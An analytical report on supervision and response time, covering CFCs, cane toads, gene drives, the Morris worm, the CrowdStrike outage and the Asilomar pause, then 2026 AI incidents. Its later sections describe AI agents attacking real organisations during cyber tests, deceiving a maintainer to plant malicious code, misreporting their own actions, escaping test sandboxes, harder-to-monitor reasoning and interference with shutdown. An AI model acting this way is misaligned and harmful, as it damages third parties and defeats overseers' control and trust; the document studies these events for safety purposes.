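Participants in a simulator are in no physical danger, so they may respond more slowly or carelessly than they would on a road. But laboratories also make supervision easier in some ways. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed in 12 events out of 100, and students met all of the failures within about an hour, whereas a pilot may go a whole career without meeting a particular fault. In 92 of the 129 driving studies, each person took part in more than one condition, which gave them practice that real drivers don't get just before they have to take over. Drivers were about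 a second faster the second time they took over.

Most experiments are also much shorter than a working day. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Reviewers found major discrepancies in 2% of the reports from the final two hours, compared with 1% earlier. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies on longer and busier shifts, and towards the end of a shift. Both studies were observational, so the cases read late in a shift may have differed in other ways. The findings are compatible with the breast-screening result, because a reader can stay accurate through one batch of images and still tire over ten hours.

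Real supervisors usually work with others, and organisations can arrange for them to check one another. English breast-screening centres send disagreements between the two readers to a third reader or a group. But according to the screening study, most centres let the second reader see the first one's decision, which makes both more likely to make the same mistake. An extra person may help most when they have nothing else to do. On the Lion Air flight that landed safely, the off-duty pilot in the spare seat was the one who noticed that the aircraft was diving.

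## Technologies whose harm continues after they are stopped

The off-duty pilot's warning on the Lion Air flight came in time because the dives ended once the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor. Other technologies have kept doing damage for days or decades after people stopped using or distributing them. These cases are evidence against the idea that people limited the harm from earlier technologies mainly by switching them off.

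### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans in the 1930s. The gases hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them seem safe but also lets them circulate for decades. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*, ultraviolet light breaks them apart once they reach the upper stratosphere. This releases chlorine atoms, each of which destroys many ozone molecules. The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

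In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. They relied on laboratory chemistry and calculation because nobody had yet measured a loss. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning every spring. The lowest reading that year was 124 Dobson units (a measure of the ozone overhead), down from 194 in 1979. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the warning.

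The original treaty only required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Later amendments ended nearly all production in those countries by 1996 and gave poorer countries until 2010. Even an immediate stop would have worked slowly. If a gas stays in the atmosphere for T years on average, the fraction left t years after the last emission is

e^(−t/T).

CFC-12 stays in the atmosphere for about 100 years on average, so 61% of it would remain 50 years after emissions stopped. CFC-11 lasts about half as long, so 37% would remain. But emissions continued after production ended, because old refrigerators and insulating foam kept leaking.

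The ozone hole was deepest in 1994, seven years after the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since declined by about a third, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. It cites the 2022 assessment by WMO and the UN Environment Programme, which projected that ozone would return to 1980 values by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 79 years after the treaty, and by about 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NASA now puts the Antarctic date in the 2070s. The dates may change again when the full version of the next assessment is released, which NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists for the end of 2026.

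It is hard to tell from any one year whether so slow a remedy is working. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole, which peaked at 10.5 million square miles, was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The UN's Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to a strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research team, said in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 peak.

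The Montreal Protocol has still prevented enormous harm. In 2009 Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which the use of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year, and two-thirds of its ozone had disappeared by 2065. Ozone also forms constantly in nature, so the layer can rebuild as the chlorine declines, although nobody can undo the skin cancers caused in the meantime.

Governments had some advantages. A few companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes became available, and a fund helped poorer countries switch. Governments could also amend the treaty as they learned more. Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to reduce those too.

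People have to keep intervening for as long as the harm continues. CFC-11 emissions rose again after 2012, although countries had reported an end to production. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* (Dhomse, Feng and colleagues, 2019) examined the consequences for the ozone hole. Scientists used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the gas to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

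A newer problem comes from chemicals that the treaty exempts because factories use them as raw materials. Negotiators had assumed that 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study that found that use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. The study estimates that this could delay recovery at middle latitudes by seven years, to about 2073. The 2022 assessment gave 2040 for most of the world, but it evidently measured recovery differently, so the length of the delay is more informative than the date.

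According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029 but could not agree on how to set up more monitoring stations. Without those stations, another illegal source could take longer to find.

### Cane toads in Australia

Unlike CFCs, which slowly decay, released animals can multiply. In 1935, Queensland's sugar industry wanted a predator for the beetles whose larvae eat sugar cane roots. The entomologist Reginald Mungomery brought about 100 cane toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released about 2,400 of their young that August.

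Australians had good reason to think such a plan could work. About ten years earlier, scientists had imported a South American moth, *Cactoblastis*, whose caterpillars destroyed most of the prickly pear cactus that had overrun vast areas of farmland. But those scientists had first tested whether the caterpillars would eat other plants. Nobody did comparable tests on the toads, or even established that they would control the beetles. The toads failed to control them, partly because the beetles' larvae live underground and the adults feed well above the ground.

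Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned that the cane toads released in Queensland could become a serious pest, and the federal government banned further releases before the end of 1935. It lifted the ban in 1936 under pressure from Queensland, and tens of thousands more toads were released. In 1935 the toads lived around only a few sugar towns, and people might still have been able to collect them, but Froggatt had no damage to point to. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before its harms are evident.

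Cane toads are poisonous and have killed large numbers of the native lizards, snakes and quolls (small marsupial predators) that try to eat them. A common estimate, not based on a count, is that Australia now has more than 200 million toads. The population would need fewer than 17 doublings to grow from the first 2,400 to that number.

The toads have also become faster. In 2006 Ben Phillips and colleagues reported in *Nature* that toads at the front of the invasion had longer legs than those behind, and that the front was advancing about five times as fast as in the early decades. The toads reached Western Australia in 2009. Researchers now hope to halt them south of Broome, where the land is so dry that toads depend on water points built for cattle. If landowners seal off enough of these, the toads may not get through. Even then, no known method would remove them from the parts of the mainland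 they already occupy.

### Gene drives

The toads spread because they breed well in Australia, but a *gene drive* spreads a chosen trait through a wild population even if the trait gives the animals no advantage. Normally a parent with one copy of a gene passes it to half its offspring. An engineered drive cuts the matching chromosome at the same place, and the cell copies the drive into that chromosome when it repairs the cut, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

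Suppose the copying always works, the animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm. The next generation then passes on a chromosome without the drive only if neither parent's chromosome carried it. If q₀ is the share without the drive at the start, the share after n generations is

qₙ = q₀^(2ⁿ).

If the gene drive starts on 1% of chromosomes, it spreads to about 28% after five generations and 92% after eight. Eight mosquito generations could take less than a year. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1%.

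Real gene drives work less smoothly, because copying sometimes fails and mutations can make a chromosome impossible to cut. Even so, in 2018 Kyros Kyrou, Andrea Crisanti and colleagues at Imperial College London collapsed two caged populations of malaria mosquitoes with a drive that makes females sterile. The drive started on 12.5% of chromosomes and spread to all the mosquitoes within 7 to 11 generations. Wild mosquitoes are more varied and scattered, so the drive might work less well on them. Nobody is known to have released an engineered gene drive in the wild.

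There is a strong argument for releasing a gene drive against malaria, which kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. A drive could reach villages that health workers rarely visit. But it could also spread into countries that had not agreed to it, and its makers could not recall it. Researchers have therefore proposed designs that limit or reverse the spread.

| Design | How it is meant to work | Drawback |
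|---|---|---|
| Daisy-chain drive | The drive has several linked parts, each of which copies the next. Nothing copies the first part, so it dies out and the others follow | People have to release more animals, probably more than once |
| Threshold drive | The trait spreads only if its carriers exceed a certain share of the population, such as half. A few strays die out, and people can reverse the spread by releasing enough wild animals | The first release has to be very large |
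| Reversal drive | A second drive overwrites the first | It is another self-spreading release, and engineered DNA remains in the population |

Limited gene drives lose much of their appeal because a health ministry would have to keep paying for releases. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who helped propose the modern form of gene drive, thinks the limits are necessary for most purposes. He once suggested using self-spreading drives against invasive species, but in 2017 he called that a mistake. In 2018, he, Charleston Noble and colleagues published a model in which a few escaped animals were often enough to spread a drive to other populations, even when resistance eventually developed.

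Supporters of gene drives against malaria can answer that a drive should cross borders when the disease does, and that more people die with every year of delay. Both sides lack field data. Researchers could collect some by testing a self-limiting drive on an isolated island, where a mistake would affect fewer places, but the test would not show what an unlimited drive would do across a continent.

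### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He did not mean it to do damage, and as a limit he had it check whether another copy was already running on a computer before settling there.

Morris realised that administrators could defeat the program by making their computers falsely report that they already had a copy. According to the appeal court's 1991 judgment in *United States v. Morris*, he therefore designed it to install itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would contact the same machine. A computer contacted 70 times in an hour would gain about ten extra copies, each of which would start contacting other computers. Machines slowed down or crashed under the load. Restarting a computer removed the program,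 but other infected computers soon reinstalled it.

That night, at Morris's request, a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the program. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Some institutions had disconnected from the network, which protected them from new copies but also cut them off from advice. Programmers at Berkeley worked out how to halt the spread within about 12 hours, and most of the disruption was over in several days. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, is a rough guess.

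The damage was temporary because the program did not destroy files. Morris understood the program better than anyone and wanted to stop it within hours of releasing it, but he could do little once thousands of copies were running on other people's computers.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, an American security company, could stop a faulty update much more quickly because it controlled its own distribution system. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the update of 19 July 2024 as part of regular operations. The update was meant to help the company's software collect data on possible new methods of attack. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the company released it at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

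By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The software runs deep inside Windows and loads early, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted. In *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), CrowdStrike told customers that it had reversed the change, and gave a workaround for computers that could not stay online long enough to receive the corrected version. In many cases, someone had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key.

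CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of its Windows installations online was back to more than 97% of its level before the update by the evening of 24 July, and to about 99% by 29 July. Reaching 99% took nearly 11 days, about 200 times as long as withdrawing the update. The percentages include computers that never crashed, so they do not show what share of the 8.5 million computers that did had recovered by either date.

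Withdrawing the update still protected every computer that had not yet downloaded it. A slower release would have protected far more. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to a representative 1% of its customers' computers and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The Stack reports that the company had relied on an automatic validator to approve such updates, without testing how they behaved on real machines. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* adds that the company was confident partly because of tests in March. CrowdStrike has since promised to improve its testing and give customers more control over when they receive updates.

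Releasing security updates slowly is risky because attackers may already be using the method that an update is meant to detect. A company could reasonably delay a routine update by an hour, but not an urgent one. The July update was for gathering data, which strengthens the case for waiting.

### Why stopping was not enough

| Case | When people noticed | When they acted | How long the effects lasted |
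|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Prediction in 1974, measured loss in 1985 | Treaty in 1987 | Antarctic recovery expected in about 2066 or the 2070s |
| Cane toads | Warning in 1935 | Ban in 1935, lifted in 1936 | Still spreading after 90 years |
| Morris worm | Within hours | Working remedy within about 12 hours | Several days |
| CrowdStrike update | Within the 78 minutes before withdrawal | Withdrawal after 78 minutes | About 99% of installations online after nearly 11 days |

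CrowdStrike responded fastest by far, but its customers still took longer to recover than most victims of the Morris worm did. The speed of a response matters less than it seems when the effects continue without their source.

To stop the harm from something that copies itself, people have to deal with nearly every copy. If a toad population doubles every year and a campaign kills 90% of the toads, the survivors need only about 3.3 years to replace them. If the campaign kills 99%, they need about 6.6 years. A partial clean-up is much more useful against CFCs, because the gas does not reproduce. A factory that captures 90% of its CFC emissions permanently prevents 90% of the harm they would have done.

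Slow correction can therefore still work when a harmful substance persists but does not reproduce. The world took 13 years to agree on a treaty, and the delay increased the damage, but new CFCs came from factories that governments could regulate. If the gas had been able to reproduce, closing the factories in 1996 would have achieved very little.

The CrowdStrike file caused so much trouble because it arrived almost everywhere before anyone had seen the result. It did not copy itself or do lasting damage to the computers. Releasing an update everywhere at once is the easiest of the problems to fix, because a company can release it in stages without making the software more predictable. This works only if the fault shows up quickly, so it would have helped little with CFCs, whose effects took decades to appear.

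Stopping a technology does more harm when people depend on it. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days after the CrowdStrike failure because it could not run its schedule without the affected computers. People needed refrigeration, so governments phased out CFCs as substitutes arrived instead of banning them at once. This kept food and medicines cold but put more chlorine into the atmosphere than an immediate ban would have.

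### The pause on recombinant DNA

When a technology cannot be recalled after release, the best time to intervene is beforehand. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the combined DNA, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a relative of bacteria that live in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread, so he postponed the experiment.

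In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have inserted DNA from animal viruses. The pause lasted until about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a continued ban on the most dangerous ones.

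As a biological precaution, researchers would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that any that escaped would not spread. For some experiments, the American rules of 1976 required that fewer than one cell in 100 million survive. Since a litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, a spill that met this standard could still leave up to 10,000 survivors. The rules therefore also required secure laboratories.

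As far as anyone knows, researchers around the world observed the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public grants that an agency could withdraw. The letter listed particular experiments, so scientists could tell what they had agreed to. They also expected the pause to be short, and the people asking for it were giving up their own work.

Nobody can say how much harm the pause in recombinant DNA research prevented. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, which could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was small. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for the pause, later considered it a mistake. Other critics object that scientists decided the matter largely among themselves and discussed only laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

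Scientists found restraint harder once they had more to gain by abandoning it. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the government had not yet approved. They said they destroyed the material when they learned it was not approved. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although most scientists in the field thought it far too early to try. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but the children will have the edited genes for life.

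Berg defended Asilomar but doubted it would be easy to repeat. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he pointed out that most of the scientists involved had worked for public institutions and could speak freely about the risks. He thought agreement would be much harder in fields where companies already dominated the research.

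## What AI tests and incidents show about predictability and response time

Events in 2026 partly tested Berg's doubts about research dominated by companies. AI agents attacked real computers while taking cybersecurity tests, and several developers stopped training runs or evaluations in response. Unlike the biologists of 1974, they stopped after something had gone wrong. These incidents, and the tests researchers ran to understand them, show how well people can predict what recent AI systems will do and how quickly people can respond.

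### How often agents left their task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures what new AI models can do. In a July 2026 hacking exercise, it asked agents based on seven models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities.

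AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving one of its maintainers, who refused the code.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
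| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence. If AISI divided the 44 runs evenly, each of the five models had about nine. A model that left its task in 10% of runs would have a 39% chance of never doing so in nine runs (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39).

The 21% for Mythos 5 is hard to apply to other situations. Mistakes in the instructions made the exercise look impossible in some runs. AISI also had not told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed, as OpenAI pointed out in its account. But in some runs agents went beyond the exercise even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. AISI had not expected behaviour this serious, and said it could not yet estimate how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

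Researchers could easily reproduce the behaviour once they knew what to look for. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the exercise from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The model behaved fairly consistently in that situation, but nobody had known beforehand that the situation would lead to an attack.

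Questioning the model would not have given a reliable warning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In its written reasoning, it often concluded without good grounds that the people were simulated. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the model's summary of its work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Other companies' models gave similar but less pronounced results.

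Models' own accounts of their actions are also unreliable. Earlier in July, AISI had reported that every model it tested in its cybersecurity evaluations sometimes tried to cheat, meaning that the model took a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When AISI questioned the models later, their answers often did not acknowledge what they had done.

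### Tests that rank the same models differently

AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour before OpenAI released it in September. It measured how often the model attacked targets outside the exercise by putting malicious code into software that other people use, which is called a *supply-chain attack*. The filters were off again, and AI models simulated the whole environment, so nobody was at risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

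OpenAI had found the opposite order in its own test of Astra and Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, compares OpenAI's results with the outside findings.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: model completed a simulated attack outside the exercise | 6.3% | 29.2% |

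Both results can be correct, because the tests used different tasks and counted different things. But a customer who had only OpenAI's figures would wrongly expect Astra to be the safer model in AISI's exercise. Epic's internal tests of its sepsis tool were misleading in a similar way. To predict how an AI system will behave in a new setting, people need to know which test resembles that setting, and nobody has a dependable way to choose that test.

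Clearer instructions helped only partly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which gave supervisors a chance to refuse. The older models, Sol and GPT-5.5, never asked. In the test, an automatic reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but the test did not measure how often. The experiments on automation bias suggest that a busy supervisor might instead have approved the request.

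AISI's main reservation about its results is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which could make the 29.2% too high or too low. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because the models' reasons for believing a target was simulated were so often invalid.

### Reading a model's reasoning and measuring its abilities

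Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers use other AI systems to scan this text for signs of trouble, which can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. OpenAI reported in its safety overview that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, mostly in adversarial tests, and concluded that developers need ways to check a model that do not depend on its chain of thought. It also reported that Astra was much less likely than Sol to take harmful actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. Developers can thus get less warning of a model's harmful actions even if it takes fewer of them on average.

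Wiener wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with the machines' performance, but people have trouble even measuring that performance. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the strongest model it had measured was already at that limit. AISI found that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete had been doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

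AISI spent five months building a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test's designers had underestimated what models could do within the same year.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run in this test took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. A security team watching for attacks would have had almost two-thirds less time to notice a typical one from the newer version. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so it could have started and finished within a single night shift.

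AISI's test had automatic protection but no security team. The models' filters were off, and a set-up error gave them a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results do not prove that a model could evade capable defenders. The results show how long an attack takes when nobody responds, and so how much time defenders would have, but not how likely they are to use it well.

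In tests by outside researchers, some models have also interfered with mechanisms meant to shut them down, so the shutdown problem is no longer purely theoretical.

### How long people took to respond

The table covers the main incidents of 2026 in which systems run by a developer or tester went beyond what they were supposed to do.

| Incident | Start | Noticed or contained | Disclosed | Known harm |
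|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July, after similar behaviour inside OpenAI from May | By Hugging Face before 16 July, by OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Agents entered the company's systems |
| OpenAI agent on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August | To the government on 10 September, publicly later that month | Agent opened non-public files, but no patient records found |
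| OpenAI agents on US government websites | Summer | Under review by 25 September | 25 September | No sign that non-public information got out |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | April | By 30 July | 30 July | Unauthorised access to their systems |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in AISI's exercise | 25 July | 28 July, with all runs stopped within an hour of the alert | 4 August | None found |

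#### Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified the agents as its own. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk by OpenAI. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Hugging Face said it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised that its own agents were responsible.

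OpenAI could have acted much earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. This is harder to excuse than the missed e-mails at Knight Capital, even though warnings always look clearer afterwards, because the signs were earlier instances of the same behaviour and not obscure messages about something else.

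METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's request and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. No human supervisor could have followed this traffic during a three-day attack, so people would have needed an automatic monitor to alert them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's request covered only 7 to 13 July. The groups' 91-page analysis is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but not about why the company overlooked the warnings in May and June.

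Safeguards on other AI models also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but ran into their restrictions and turned to a Chinese model instead, Axios reported in July. Filters that make attacks harder can therefore also slow the response to an attack, unless developers arrange access for defenders beforehand.

#### Medicare and the slower cases

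An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found among them. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

For the first 44 to 74 days of this delay, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and better monitoring could have shortened that period. OpenAI then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. No technical limit explains this second period, although a company needs some time to establish what happened before reporting it. If the files had contained passwords, for almost three months the government could not have known to change them.

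Anthropic's incidents lasted even longer. Beginning in April, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The evaluators believed the harm was impossible, so they had little reason to look for it. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July and later gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

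Other developers have had similar incidents. Press reports in August said a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and Kumari identifies the model as Muse Spark. The Indian Express lists Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the developers that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The well-known incidents are therefore a small part of the total, though many of the others may have been minor.

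Manifold Security, which sells AI security, has compiled a list of 59 publicly reported AI agent incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The true median is probably longer, because undiscovered incidents have no disclosure date and recent incidents can appear in the list only if they were disclosed quickly. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, which makes it harder for other companies to prevent similar incidents.

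#### AISI's hour

AISI had the fastest response in the table. Its security team received an alert about unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. The people running the exercise began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. They had the authority to act, and the exercise had a safe state because stopping it would harm nobody.

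However, the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July. The response took an hour from the alert but up to three days from the start of the fault, and nearly all the delay was in noticing the fault. The alert came from general security monitoring, as AISI was not monitoring the exercise itself. AISI has since begun adding monitors that can flag or block an action as it happens, and it no longer gives agents open internet access by default.

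### The pauses and how they ended

In response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced in August a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

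OpenAI began a second pause on about 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause covered training and internal use of the company's most capable models. OpenAI made it public on 25 September, hours after disclosing the incidents on US government websites, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the internet access to 2 September, which would mean the company waited more than two weeks before pausing, but most accounts fit the later date.

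OpenAI used the pause to set teams of AI agents against its own defences. The agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and barred internet access during training of its most advanced models. The pause exposed the weaknesses before a research model could use them, but it also showed how poor containment was two months after the Hugging Face attack.

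OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its products. In late October, METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

In late September OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to doubts about whether existing safeguards would be enough for newer models. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that broke into Zero Energy. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports OpenAI's explanation that AISI had tested an earlier version and that the public version has stricter protections against dangerous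 cybersecurity requests. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra therefore delayed the product line by only a few weeks.

Training is one of the easiest things in AI to stop. A half-trained model can sit on a disk for months without harming anyone, and the company can resume training from the same point later. The main drawback is losing time to competitors. These pauses show that companies will accept a delay of a few weeks after an embarrassing incident. They are weaker evidence that companies would accept a longer pause or switch off a product that customers depend on.

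### How far the record is reassuring

People did stop these systems, and the known damage was small. Many of the incidents involved research systems running with fewer safeguards than a released product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model that the public could not use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the safeguards on the company's products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Anthropic said that its internal systems would have immediately flagged what Mythos 5 did in AISI's exercise.

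These claims are plausible, but they come from the companies and are about events that did not happen. AI companies also routinely run models with reduced safeguards, because developers and testers need to see what a model can do without them. The newest and least understood models therefore spend their first months in the settings where the incidents occurred. This supports the AI Futures Project's objection to relying on slow adoption.

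It is also unclear how much human intervention limited the damage. At Hugging Face the agents were looking for answers to the test they were taking. An employee who helped write the company's own investigation said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The attack had ended a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If they had been destroying data, OpenAI's response would have come too late to save any of it, so the harm was limited largely because of what the agents were trying to do.

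In AISI's exercise, people outside the institute prevented harm. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public became suspicious and opened it only in a secure environment. AISI concluded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. Both people were reviewing specific code that strangers had sent them, which people do better than waiting for a rare alarm. Neither had agreed to be a safeguard in a government test, and nobody knows how many others would have been as careful.

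### Attacks that the operator does not want to stop

In the incidents so far, the company running the agents wanted them to stop once it knew what they were doing. Attackers who use AI agents want them to continue, so the victims have to contain the attack themselves.

Several cases from late 2026 suggest that people may have little time to intervene. AI agents reportedly got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). In December, the AI search company Perplexity responded in time to block an autonomous agent that was looking for credentials to its cloud computing service, but related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

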